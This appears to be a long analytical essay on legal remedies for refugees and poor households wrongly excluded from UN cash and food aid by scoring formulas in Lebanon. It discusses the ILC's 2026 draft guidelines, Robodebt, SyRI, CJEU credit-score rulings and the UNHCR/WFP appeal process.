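The International Law Commission has tried to set out what organizations owe to people who cannot sue them. It adopted twelve draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Guidelines 8 to 12 concern disputes with private parties, meaning any person or body other than a state or an international organization.

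The guidelines are recommendations, so even the word "shall" in them is not binding by itself. The drafters still argued over the verbs, because "shall" suggests that a duty already exists in law. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explained the choices on behalf of the drafting committee, which he chaired.

Under Guideline 8, the parties "should" settle their dispute in good faith and a spirit of cooperation, by whatever means suit the dispute, taking account of any "disparity between them". The original draft copied the rule for disputes with states, and the mention of disparity was added late. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, objected in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* that a free choice of means favours the stronger side. He pointed out that private parties mostly cannot go to court and many cannot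 afford arbitration, which leaves them with mediators and claims boards that often belong to the organization itself.

Guideline 9 is addressed to states and provides that the immunity of organizations "is to be respected". The wording is a compromise. Several members, including Oyarzábal, wanted "shall" because treaties already make immunity compulsory, while others thought "should" was the right word for a set of recommendations.

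Guideline 10 is new and is meant to balance the guideline before it. Organizations are to "endeavour" to settle their disputes with private parties. The committee considered "shall settle" but did not want to oblige organizations to reach a result. Organizations "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement, wording close to that of section 29 but without the restriction to private law. The guideline's last sentence also uses "shall" and concerns access to justice, though this need not mean a court-like procedure for every dispute.

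Dropping the private law restriction is the most important change for people refused aid. The international lawyer Rishi Gulati had urged the Commission to recognize an express duty to provide dispute settlement for private persons, and guideline 10 comes close to doing so. However, the guideline's legal basis is weaker than the word "shall" suggests. Fife cites the headquarters agreement between Canada and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which covers disputes of any kind, but that agreement does not bind WFP or UNHCR.

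Under Guideline 11, courts or "reasonable alternative means" "should" become more widely accessible. The guideline takes the phrase "reasonable alternative means" from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, though the European Court had already used it in *Waite and Kennedy*. The text gives arbitration and administrative tribunals as examples after the words "which may include", and Fife says this wording is broad enough to cover an ombudsperson. Some members would have preferred separate rules for different kinds of claim.

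Whatever form the procedure takes, it "shall be effective" and must not amount to "arbitrariness or denial of justice". A procedure is effective if it eventually resolves the dispute, with a third party's help if necessary. In international law, a denial of justice usually means refusing to hear someone or giving them a grossly unfair hearing. The UN's answer to the Haitian victims would be hard to defend by this standard, because nobody ever heard their claims. The Kosovo Panel heard people but was not effective, because UNMIK ignored it. An ombudsperson without binding powers could meet the standard if management usually followed the recommendations.

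Guideline 12 covers only procedures that resemble a court, such as arbitration and administrative tribunals. These must meet the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights, including independent and impartial adjudicators and due process. Some members wanted to call these requirements "fair trial guarantees". Oyarzábal asked the Commission to add accessibility to the list, meaning that cost, language or distance should not prevent people from using the procedures in practice. The committee did not change the list. An ombudsperson falls outside guideline 12, although Fife says the commentary will make clear that less formal procedures are not exempt from such requirements.

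Oyarzábal also wanted future headquarters agreements to make immunity conditional on a proper way of settling disputes. The guidelines contain no such condition, so an organization that ignored guideline 10 would keep its immunity under guideline 9.

The Commission adopted the commentaries on 23 July and issued its final report on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026). The General Assembly's legal committee held its debate from 26 to 28 October (UN General Assembly Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026). Governments and organizations can now send written comments before the Commission revises the text on second reading. The Commission usually allows more than a year for comments. The Assembly elects a new Commission in 2027, so some of the members who finish the work will probably be new.

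### Is a wrongful refusal a private law claim?

Until the guidelines change what organizations do, the widow in Tripoli has to show that her complaint falls under section 29. She lost a winter's cash assistance because the agencies' records wrongly include her brother-in-law's income. No reported decision settles whether a mistake like this is a private law matter.

WFP's lawyers would probably argue that it is not. The agency's main function is choosing who gets food aid, and it uses the formula to do so. With a fixed budget, any change to the formula moves money from some poor families to others, which is a policy decision. National law often draws a similar line. Someone refused a welfare benefit usually appeals to a tribunal or an administrative court rather than suing the ministry for negligence. The UN has also treated claims about sewage and contaminated camps as matters of policy,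 so it would have little trouble treating claims about a targeting formula the same way.

The widow could reply that she accepts WFP's policy of helping households below a certain line. Her complaint is that someone failed to update a file, and with correct records her household would have been below that line. Reinisch suggests a test that helps her. A claim that would stop an organization from carrying out its functions is not a private law claim, but a claim for compensation may be if the organization harmed people or property while carrying them out. The model agreement for peacekeeping missions also supports this distinction, since it provides for claims over injuries that troops cause while doing their job. According to Reinisch, WFP itself treats claims for wrongful injury as private law matters.

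The widow's claim is harder to make than those of people injured by cholera or lead because she suffered no physical harm and had no legal right to the money she did not receive. Many legal systems are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and even more reluctant to award them for a failure to provide a benefit. Her case would be stronger if one of her children had become ill because the family could not buy food, but she would then have to prove that the missing cash caused the illness.

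Other automated decisions fit section 29 better. If a model wrongly flags a family for fraud and staff pass the accusation on, the complaint looks like defamation, which organizations have generally accepted as a private law matter. If triage software marks a request for protection as a duplicate and the sender is attacked while waiting, the complaint looks like a negligent injury claim.

A complaint that the formula gives too little weight to disability, or that the cut-off is too low, is about policy even if the complainant is right. But if a programmer enters a weight with the wrong sign, so that having a disabled child lowers a family's priority, the harm comes from a mistake that nobody chose as policy. Like harm from a clerk's typing error, it is not political, even if it affects thousands of households.

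The better view is that mistakes in data or code can give rise to private law claims, at least when they injure someone, but disputes about priorities cannot. The UN would probably reject both kinds of claim, judging by Haiti and Kosovo. A refused family cannot tell which kind of problem it has unless someone examines the file and the formula, and nobody has to do that if the UN rejects the claim as political at the start.

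Guideline 10 would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the difference between private and public law. The Commission defines a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact in which one side rejects the other's claim. "My brother-in-law moved out two years ago" is a claim about a point of fact, so there would be a dispute if WFP denied it or refused to correct the record.

Even then, the usual methods under section 29 would suit her badly. At the $75 a month that Abu Firas's family received, a full cycle from November to June is worth $600, far less than an arbitrator would charge.

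## What a reviewer needs to judge an automated decision

Even a free hearing would help the widow in Tripoli only if the reviewer could work out whether her score was right. She can prove that her brother-in-law moved out, but how much his name changed her score depends on the formula the agencies built.

### From a survey to a cut-off

Altındağ and colleagues set the weights in the Lebanese formula using a survey in which interviewers asked 4,364 Syrian refugee households about their spending in April and May 2018. The researchers matched the answers to UNHCR's records on the same families, which covered age, sex, education, disability, former occupation, district and much else.

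They then ran a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which the recorded facts best predict spending. The version they used, called lasso, limits the total size of the weights:

minimize Σ(yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₖxᵢₖ)², subject to |b₁| + … + |bₖ| ≤ λ

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of household i's monthly spending per person, and the sum runs over all the surveyed households. The limit, λ, pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero. Without it, a formula can fit chance patterns in one sample and then predict poorly for other households. The researchers chose the limit by dividing the sample into ten parts, then repeatedly fitting the formula to nine of them and testing it on the tenth.

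Once the weights are settled, the agencies can score and rank every registered household, even if its file has gaps, because "unknown" has its own category.

The analysts also make choices that a family would be unlikely to guess. Aid raises a household's spending, so a formula that counted current aid might cut a family off because the aid had worked. The researchers therefore set the weights on current aid to zero by hand before the agencies used the scores.

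A small calculation with invented weights shows what the widow's reviewer would have to do. Suppose the formula is:

log of predicted spending = 5.0 − 0.1 × (household size) + 1.2 × (share of working-age men)

With the brother-in-law on file, the household has six members, one of them a working-age man. The result is 5.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 4.6, or about $99 per person a month. Without him, the result is 5.0 − 0.5 + 0 = 4.5, or about $90. If there is only enough money for households up to $95, she gets no cash because the record is outdated.

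Removing him, though, leaves the household without a working-age man, which lowers the prediction, but also makes the household smaller, which raises it. If the weight on household size were −0.3 instead of −0.1, correcting the record would make her family look better off. So a reviewer with only her file could confirm the mistake but could not tell whether it had harmed her.

### How often the Lebanese model was wrong

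Altındağ and colleagues counted a household as severely vulnerable if it spent less than $87 per person a month, the Lebanese government's estimate of subsistence. About half of the refugees fell below that line. The model missed 26.7% of them (its exclusion error), and 30.9% of the households it selected were above the line (its inclusion error). In a 2019 version of the paper, Altındağ and colleagues estimated that both errors would have been about 49% under a lottery.

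The researchers also tested the model on families whose data had not been used to build it, a careful check that few programmes of this kind get. In July 2018, pairs of interviewers visited 521 such households without knowing what the model had predicted for them. The error rates were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than the 31% to 32% the researchers had calculated for the same districts from the original survey.

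Still, 26.7% is not a reliable estimate of the exclusion error in a real year's programme, because it assumes that about 55% of refugees receive aid. The researchers found that the error rate rises as the number of places falls, and recent budgets have left many families below the line without cash.

A high error rate doesn't prove that an agency chose badly, because the alternatives have errors too. Visiting every household with a short questionnaire would have reduced the exclusion error to 24.3%, but at $25 a visit it would have cost about $5 million. That money could have supported some 2,300 more families, which the researchers estimate is roughly the number that the better data would have saved from wrongful exclusion. Adding one question about a family's type of housing was cheaper and closed most of the gap.

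A more recent evaluation, reported in Dunsch's *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, compared four ways of choosing households in Lebanon between January 2024 and February 2025 and found that combining them selected more vulnerable families. Before calling a formula unreasonable, a reviewer should compare it with options like these rather than with perfect targeting.

### Separating ranking errors from the budget

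A hypothetical programme illustrates what an appeal can and cannot fix. Of 10,000 households, 4,000 are poor, but the programme has money for only 3,000. The agency ranks all 10,000 with a formula and selects the top 3,000, of which 2,100 are poor and 900 are not.

| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Not selected | 1,900 | 5,100 | 7,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

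The exclusion error is 47.5% (1,900 of 4,000 poor households). Even a perfect ranking would have left out 1,000 of them, because the budget covered only 3,000 places. Ranking errors account for the other 900, one for each place that went to a household that was not poor.

This split counts places and does not sort the 1,900 families into two groups. To find out whether a particular family lost its place through a ranking error, a reviewer would have to compare it with other households and establish whether it was among the poorest 3,000. An agency that gives everyone "budget constraints" as the reason, as in the message to Abu Firas, may be telling each family the truth while leaving 900 mistakes undisclosed.

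Suppose that a tenth of the 1,900 appeal and half of them succeed. The agency corrects 95 cases, and 1,805 poor families are still without aid. Some never heard of the appeal, some had no phone credit and others assumed that the computer was right. If the budget is fixed, the agency also has to take the 95 places from other households. It could take them from the 900 that are not poor, but it doesn't know which ones those are.

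An appeal of this kind provides individual correction, which changes the outcome for the person who complained. Group correction changes the system and the outcomes of everyone affected by the same error, including those who did not complain. If one faulty line of code caused 400 of the 900 ranking errors, a single successful appeal could in principle lead to all 400 being corrected, but only if the reviewer asked why the score was wrong and had the power to act on the answer. Checking a random sample of refusals could reveal the same fault even if no one complained.

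### Four faults and the evidence for each

Wrong data is the easiest fault to prove. The widow needs a document or a witness, and the reviewer needs her record as it stood on the day the agency computed the score, since staff may have updated it afterwards. Refugee records go out of date quickly because people move often. In the Lebanese data, education was unknown for 12% of people. A blank entry can change the score, though a family might not think of it as an error.

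A prediction can be wrong even when the data is correct. In Lebanon, the households with the highest predicted spending tended to be small and to include working-age men. Two brothers in their twenties fit that description, but if neither can find work, the formula will overestimate what they spend. Their file contains no errors to correct, so the reviewer needs evidence of how they live, usually from a home visit. To find out whether the model overestimates young men's spending in general, the reviewer also needs error rates for that group, because an average for all refugees could hide the problem.

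A complaint about an unfair rule concerns what the agency chose to measure or reward, and the data may be correct and the prediction accurate. The Lebanese formula predicts spending because the agencies defined need as low spending, a definition that Altındağ and colleagues took as given. But a family can keep its spending up by borrowing or by sending its children to work. In the July 2018 visits, interviewers rated how desperate each household's ways of coping were. Families with more desperate methods had slightly higher predicted spending (a correlation of 0.13), so the formula was slightly more likely to exclude them. The link is weak, but the researchers concluded that such families should have another way to be considered. To judge whether a rule is unfair, a reviewer needs the rule itself, the agency's reasons for it and figures on whom it excludes.

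The remaining fault is using a model for a purpose it wasn't tested for. The 2018 test covered Syrian refugees in Lebanon when the pound had a fixed exchange rate, and checked whether the model could identify families below $87. UNHCR used a different formula for refugees of other nationalities. Applying the Syrian formula to Iraqi families, or keeping the 2018 weights after the currency collapsed, would have been risky. It would be worse to treat families who spent more than the model predicted as fraud suspects, because with errors this large, many honest people would be accused. To detect this fault, a reviewer needs the test report and a record of every use the agency makes of the scores, since the complainant's file contains almost no evidence of it.

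One refusal can involve several of these faults. The order in which a reviewer checks for them matters, because an agency that corrects a wrong phone number or birth date may close the case without checking the formula.

### Why triage and risk scores are harder to check

A reviewer can check a decision about aid by sending two interviewers to the family's house to add up what it spends, though this is expensive. A decision by triage software is harder to check because there is less to measure. Suppose a program puts a woman's request for protection at the back of the queue and staff answer it six weeks later. The file will show that the agency received her request and answered it. To prove harm, she would have to show when staff would have read her message without the software, and what would have happened then. The reviewer would need records of when each message arrived, when it was opened,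 and which category the program gave it, as well as a sample of low-priority messages for a person to reread. Few complainants could ask for this evidence, since most don't know that a program sorted their message.

Officials usually look for fraud only among the people a risk score has flagged, so nobody knows how much fraud the model missed or whether a random check would have found just as much. If officials search mainly in poor neighbourhoods, most of the fraud they find will be there. If analysts then train the next model on those results, it will mostly flag people in the same neighbourhoods.

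A model can look accurate even when most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 families lied to obtain aid. A model flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest families, which is 495. Of the 575 families flagged, 86% have done nothing wrong, yet the agency could truthfully advertise that its model catches 80% of fraud and clears 95% of honest families.

An investigation that finds no fraud may not clear a family of suspicion, since an official can always suspect that the fraud was well hidden. When a program rates a traveller a danger and border guards turn him back as a result, the rating is even harder to check, because nobody will ever learn what he would have done if they had let him in.

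### How courts and inquiries obtained the evidence

Governments have made mistakes of all these kinds, and courts that had jurisdiction over them have forced some of the evidence into the open.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, applied a faulty calculation to accurate income data. To find welfare recipients who might have been overpaid, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout, and so to owe money. The person then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

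From 2017, members of the country's administrative appeals tribunal set aside some of these debts as unlawful. They could see the claimant's file and bind the government, but only in the case before them. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government neither appealed them nor stopped the scheme. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, after Deanna Amato had sued in the Federal Court. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

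A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023. It found 2014 advice in which government lawyers warned that averaging income did not fit the law. An individual appeal was unlikely to uncover that advice. But the commission could only recommend changes, and by then the scheme was over.

In the Netherlands, the government lost a case over its SyRI system partly because the court never saw how the model worked. SyRI linked data from the tax office, benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies to identify people worth investigating for fraud. Officials did not separately notify the people it flagged, who could find out only by asking. A coalition of civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals therefore challenged the law behind the system, without having to show that it had flagged any of them. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported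 that the government refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew its inferences, and that the judges did not accept the need for secrecy.

The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated the right to private life because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", though it accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. Philip Alston, the UN expert who had condemned the handling of the Haitian claims, supported the challenge. The American Society of International Law quotes his brief as warning of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society". The ruling ended the system for everyone but did not establish how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged.

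The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on two cases about credit scores. In one, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

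Organizations can make the same excuse whenever one calculates a result and another signs the decision. A refugee in Kakuma whose category depends on a government registry and two UN agencies could hear from each that the decisive step happened elsewhere. Under this ruling, UNHCR's assurance that its staff make the final decisions would also be weak evidence if they almost always followed a score. The ruling doesn't bind UNHCR, but the reasoning is sound for any reviewer to use.

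The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. The score came from Dun & Bradstreet, and the information that the firm gave her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what she would need in order to check the score. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert listed:

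- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the firm gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value;
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Other people's scores let the expert test whether the formula actually produces the results. Without them, a firm could hand over a formula it had never used.

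The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much different data would have changed the result. For the widow, such an explanation would read, "The agencies predicted $99 because their records include your brother-in-law, and the cut-off was $95. Without him, the prediction would have been $90."

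Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a firm must give the disputed information to the regulator or judge, who then decides how much the complainant may see. Aid agencies also have reasons to withhold information, because families who knew the formula's weights might misreport their circumstances, and other households' records are private. The same solution would work for them. A reviewer could examine the formula and the comparison files in confidence and give the family only the explanation.

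The weak point of this route is that it is slow. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU was still explaining what the firm had to disclose.

### Seven tests for a substitute

These cases suggest seven tests for any body that is supposed to replace a court.

1. **Open to outsiders.** People affected by a decision can complain without having a contract or a job with the organization, and without its consent. Groups should be able to complain too, because people who don't know that a program has flagged them cannot do it themselves.
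2. **Independent.** The people who made the decision do not choose the reviewer, cannot remove the reviewer for an unwelcome finding and do not decide which complaints the reviewer may hear.
3. **Access to the model and data.** The reviewer can obtain the file as it stood at the time, the formula, the cut-off, the test results and the scores of comparable households.
4. **Technical skill.** The reviewer can recalculate a score and recognize a misused model, or can hire someone who can, as the Vienna court did.
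5. **Power to suspend.** The reviewer can stop a decision from taking effect, or stop the use of a system, until the review is over. Winter cash that arrives in June has missed its purpose.
6. **Power over groups.** The reviewer can order group correction. Australia's tribunal lacked this power, and the government went on issuing the same unlawful debts to other people.
7. **Binding result.** The organization must carry out the decision. The Kosovo panel's findings show what can happen when it need not.

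How much each test matters depends on the fault. A junior official with access to the records can correct an outdated family list, and independence adds little if that official is willing to look. A reviewer dealing with a coding error needs access, skill and power over groups. If someone complains that the agency should favour disabled people over large families, even a body that passed all seven tests should hesitate to impose its own preference. It could reasonably require the agency to publish the rule, give reasons and show whom the rule excludes.

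The tests also conflict. An agency's own analysts have the skill and data to review a formula but lack independence, and an independent outside judge may need months to understand it. Suspension is also risky in an aid programme. If a reviewer froze the formula in the invented example and payments stopped with it, 2,100 poor families would lose their cash because of a step meant to protect the 1,900 who never received any. A sensible order would continue existing payments and stop only new cuts, but that would need funding.

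## Appeals inside United Nations aid programmes

An appeal within an aid programme ought to be the quickest remedy for a family refused aid, because the agency already has the file, the formula and the analysts. UNHCR and WFP introduced an appeal for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2018 and suspended it in April 2025. It brought thousands of families back into the cash programme, but the agencies did not design it to check whether the facts in a family's file were right.

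### One claim, step by step

Suppose the widow in Tripoli learned in autumn 2023 that she would receive no cash from December. Her case begins with the file UNHCR opened when it registered her. Refugees are supposed to renew their registration every two years and report any changes in the family before then, but *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues, 2023) found a large backlog, with some refugees waiting up to two years for an appointment. One interviewee said that only 58.1% of the records were less than two years old in 2022, the year UNHCR took on 71 extra workers to catch up.

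Development Analytics, the consultancy that recalibrates the formula every year, tested the effect of old data and found no substantial risk. Many of the other people the evaluators interviewed were still worried about it. Both could be right, because outdated records might barely change the average error but still cause a particular family to lose its cash assistance.

The agencies then score every household and rank it by predicted spending. A household counts as severely vulnerable if its predicted spending is below the cost of a minimal basket of food and other essentials. After Lebanon's economy collapsed, about 90% of registered refugees were below that threshold. In June 2022, 264,000 households qualified for general cash aid and 176,000 received it. Thousands of households in the ranking were only a fraction of a dollar apart, so one outdated entry could move a family past thousands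 of others.

Families learn by text message whether they have lost their aid and how to appeal. At the time of the evaluation, families who had received nothing the year before did not get this message, so they might never learn that they could appeal. For the cycle starting in December 2023, WFP accepted claims from 30 October to 11 December. The widow could have used an online form or gone through agency staff, who asked the same questions.

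Since 2019 the agencies have compared claims with a list of household profiles that the formula tends to miss because they are rare. In 2021 the list had 19 profiles, including elderly people without support, single mothers caring for children with special needs, and families with several disabled members. If the widow's children are healthy, she fits none of these examples. The full list is secret, so she cannot know whether she fits another profile.

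The process had no obvious way to handle the widow's actual complaint, that her brother-in-law had moved out. The evaluators had recommended home visits where a claim contradicted the registration file, but UNHCR and WFP refused. Their *Management Response Follow UP from WFP and UNHCR Country Offices* (2024) explains that about 70% of claims came through the web form, which gave staff little means of verifying them, and that the agencies thought visits too expensive. They also did not want people to use appeals to update registration data. The widow would have had to ask UNHCR separately to correct her file, and then normally wait for the next yearly scoring.

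The evaluators reasonably warned that letting staff use their own judgement on appeals could undermine a system whose main attraction is that it applies the same rule to everyone. Home visits only for people who complain would also give them an advantage over equally poor neighbours. But taking a man off a household's record when he no longer lives there requires no such judgement, because the agencies could rerun the same formula with the right number of people.

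### How many appeals succeeded

Figures for three cycles show how rarely a claim led to cash.

| Cycle | Claims | Households re-included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | about 90,000 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 2021–22 | 92,479 | about 10,000 | 11% |
| 2023–24 | 144,000 | 12,869 | 9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the first cycle, the agencies reconsidered only families whom the formula had placed below the line but who had missed out for lack of money, so the appeal did not correct any scoring errors. An earlier review, cited by O'Callaghan and colleagues, concluded that simply adding 3,000 families to the programme would have been cheaper and fairer. In 2021–22, the agencies also looked for families who fitted one of the eight most severe profiles but had not appealed. If the total includes them, the success rate for people who appealed was below 11%.

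None of these percentages measures how often the formula was wrong. Each agency set a quota for appeals in advance, and most claimants had no chance because they did not fit a profile. Some people the evaluators interviewed said the process gave refugees false hope. The agencies did not tell households that they had been turned down a second time, and some households kept calling the hotline to find out.

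The agencies keep the criteria secret because they fear that families would give false information to fit them. The secrecy also protects the formula from manipulation by staff, and the evaluators thought it helped make the selection impartial. But they found it excessive, because UNHCR can scrutinize any change a family requests to its registration. The evaluators could not see the appeal profiles, and recommended that the agencies identify and publish any that would be hard to fake. The agencies agreed to explain their approach better but would not commit to publishing any criteria. By August 2024 they had paused work on a video about how they select families, because the method might change.

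The agencies should be able to tell a family something useful without revealing the weights. A message to the widow could list the household members the agencies used to calculate her score. She would spot the mistake immediately, and a family hoping to cheat would learn almost nothing.

### Four methods, four different lists

A large experiment by WFP shows how much can depend on the choice of method. It concerned food parcels for Lebanese citizens, not cash for refugees. In January 2024 a shortage of money forced WFP to reduce one part of that programme from 58,501 households to 25,160. As Dunsch reports, the researchers divided the households at random into four equal groups and used a different method to choose who would keep the parcels in each:

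- a proxy means test that predicted spending per person;
- one that predicted how often the household ate different kinds of food;
- one that predicted a combined measure of spending, food and ability to cope;
- a categorical score, which added up points for features such as disability or unemployment, weighted according to a survey of 28 local experts.

Every method kept the 43% of households it ranked as most vulnerable. The random allocation made the four groups alike at the start, so later differences between them should come from the method.

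The lists differed widely. Women headed 53% of the households selected by the categorical score, compared with 25–32% under the three proxy means tests. The researchers also calculated each household's result under the other methods. For 61% of households, at least one method would have continued the parcels and at least one would have stopped them, so whether these households kept receiving food depended partly on which method WFP applied to them.

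About 52% of the households that lost their parcels appealed. The rate was 50% under the spending formula and 56% under the categorical score, although everyone received the same message and nobody learned which method had excluded them. Of the excluded households that the other three methods would all have kept, 62% appealed, compared with 50% of those that no method would have kept. An appeal is therefore some sign of need, but a weak one, because half of the lowest-priority households also appealed.

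WFP made little use of that signal. By June 2024 it had reversed its decision in fewer than 1% of appeals, and after July it accepted about another 2%, which together would be around 500 households. A WFP factsheet (2025) gives a higher figure of 1,500 households by August 2024, perhaps because it also counts people affected by a second round of cuts in July.

The researchers surveyed 6,400 households in May and June 2024 and again in early 2025, asking about topics including food, spending, debt, mental health and trust. No method consistently led to better average results across the households that kept their parcels and those that lost them. This supports the agencies in one respect, since a reviewer would struggle to show that any of the methods was unreasonable. But it does little to help an excluded family, because the average can stay the same even when the choice of method changes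 who goes hungry.

The experiment is weaker evidence about errors than its size suggests. WFP's census of the 58,501 households did not record the spending and food consumption that the formulas were meant to predict, so the researchers could not directly count the poor families each method missed and instead judged poverty from signs such as household possessions. Of the households that the categorical score excluded, 38% were in the poorer half by this measure, compared with 30% for the proxy means tests. The researchers took this, together with the appeal rates, as evidence that categorical scoring makes more mistakes. That is plausible, but people also appeal because they have heard that appeals work or because they have nothing to lose. The results also don't give an error rate for the refugee formula, which uses different data about a different population.

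The clearest findings are that six months after losing aid, people were eating less well, buying more food on credit and reporting lower life satisfaction, and that the most vulnerable households suffered most. For the study, 960 households received parcels for an extra six months and a warning that these would then end. Once the parcels stopped, these households were about as badly off as those given short notice. Most families had no way of saving for the loss, so early warning is a poor substitute for a correct decision. The later survey may understate the harm, because the war in autumn 2024 led WFP to give emergency cash to 74% of the households it had cut off.

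### Why the agencies closed the appeal

The suspension for refugees began with the April to September 2025 cycle. WFP blamed a lack of funds. Refugees could still raise concerns and receive counselling, but the agencies would not reconsider them for aid.

The June to August 2026 cycle also had no separate appeal. The agencies used a formula alongside their other priorities and announced the results on 18 June. WFP said there was no separate appeal because the cycle was short and the agencies had already used all available funds to select as many families as possible.

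The first reason was a good one, because the 2023–24 appeal took from October to February, and a similar process in June 2026 would have outlasted the three months of aid. That reason does not apply to the current cycle, which runs for eight months, from November 2026 to June 2027. For this cycle, UNHCR relies only on the budget.

A fixed budget limits what an appeal can pay. From November 2025 to April 2026, the agencies expected to have money for about 90,300 households, or half of the people who qualified, according to a later factsheet by WFP (2025). Reserving 2% of those places for appeals would have left some 1,800 families without cash until the agencies finished their reviews. Almost all of these families would have been poor, and the agencies could fairly object to making them wait so that others could appeal.

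However, finding an error does not require an extra place in the programme. If the agencies showed families their records before finalizing the ranking, they could correct mistakes while the whole budget was still available. Some poor families would still get nothing, but fewer would miss out because of outdated records.

Places also become free during a cycle. In 2025 the agencies suspended payments to 42,000 households while UNHCR checked whether they were still in Lebanon, and about 20,000 were back in the programme by mid-September. UNHCR says that it and WFP may add particularly vulnerable families to the current cycle if funding permits. Without appeals, the agencies will have to look for those families largely in the same records they were using when they missed them.

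Even a small random check of refused households would help. Visiting 1,000 of them would cost $25,000, at the $25 a visit that Altındağ and colleagues used in their estimates. The same money would cover eight months of cash for about 22 families at the top 2025 rate of $145 a month. If the visits revealed a fault in the formula, the agencies could correct it for everyone in the next ranking.

WFP's own food parcel programme is the best evidence that an aid programme can hear appeals on a tight budget. In mid-2025 it had assessments of 97,100 Lebanese households, some of them made in 2024, but money for only 21,100. It kept the appeal open, found about 2,600 more households eligible and began to include them in August. The refugee programme is larger and its funding may have been less flexible, but WFP ran both programmes in Lebanon during the same funding crisis.

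### Hotlines, investigators and data protection officers

When the appeal is closed, a refugee can still call a hotline. UNHCR and WFP shared a call centre until 2021 and have since run their own. Most complaints to the shared centre were about who had been selected for aid, which its operators could not change. They could record a claim if an appeal was open, or pass a problem to the responsible agency. Hotlines work well for a lost bank card because the person answering can arrange a replacement.

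A hotline can do more if the agency acts on what callers tell it. In mid-2025, 28% of the Lebanese families WFP chose for food parcels had first come to its attention through its call centre and other feedback channels. WFP had assessed 25,000 households that asked for help this way. Refugees who made the same kind of call, however, got at most advice or a referral to another service.

Both agencies also have an inspector general, whose office investigates fraud, corruption and abuse. That office is the right place to report an official who asks a refugee for money in return for a place on the list. But an outdated family record is not misconduct, so an investigator who found nothing else wrong would have no reason to order a new score. Internal auditors are better able to address a faulty formula because they can examine a whole programme, but they report to management and governing bodies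 and do not decide claims from families. The Joint Inspection Unit, whose independent inspectors review management across the UN system and make recommendations, does not decide such claims either.

The widow's best chance may be a data protection request. UNHCR's data protection policy, introduced in 2015 and broadened in 2022, allows refugees to request access to their personal data and to have mistakes corrected. WFP's guide to data protection contains similar rights. She could use these rights to have her brother-in-law removed from the file. This would correct the cause of the problem, but it would not entitle her to a new decision. A data protection officer can advise the programme's managers about the record, but the managers still decide who receives cash.

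### What the UN's rules on AI promise

In 2022 the heads of the UN system's organizations endorsed principles for the ethical use of AI. Under these principles, an organization should tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about their rights or benefits, and people should be able to find out the reasons for it. Humans must be able to override the system. The organization should also investigate harm that AI causes and take appropriate action.

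These are good commitments, and a text message that mentions only "budget constraints" would not meet them. They may not apply to an econometric formula like the Lebanese one, but a family needs an explanation just as much, whatever the agencies call the program.

The bigger weakness is enforcement, since the principles create no body to hear complaints, set no deadline for an answer and give no one a right to compensation. Each organization has to provide these itself, and UNHCR's AI strategy does not provide them for families that a fraud model flags. The UN's data protection principles of 2018 are similarly general. Organizations should tell people how to request access or correction "as appropriate and whenever possible", which leaves each organization to decide when it is possible.

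### Refugee status, resettlement and the queue

UNHCR offers a much better appeal when it decides whether someone is a refugee, which it does in many countries that lack a working asylum system. An officer interviews the applicant and issues a decision, and UNHCR's procedural standards require written notice of a refusal. The applicant then normally has at least 30 days to appeal. A different officer must decide the appeal and can look again at both the facts and the law, but that officer also works for UNHCR.

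Applicants can appeal a refusal, but not the order in which UNHCR handles cases. Staff can give priority to people with urgent needs, or use a shorter procedure for applicants from countries where most claims succeed. An applicant wrongly left in the ordinary queue may wait much longer for an interview, and has no decision to appeal in the meantime. She can ask the office to reconsider her priority, but may not know that it has set one.

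Resettlement, in which a refugee moves permanently to another country, offers even less recourse. UNHCR identifies candidates and submits their cases, and the receiving country decides whether to accept them. Nobody has a right to resettlement, and refugees whom UNHCR does not put forward have no equivalent of the status appeal. Some countries let applicants they refuse ask for a review, but this does not help refugees whose cases UNHCR never submitted.

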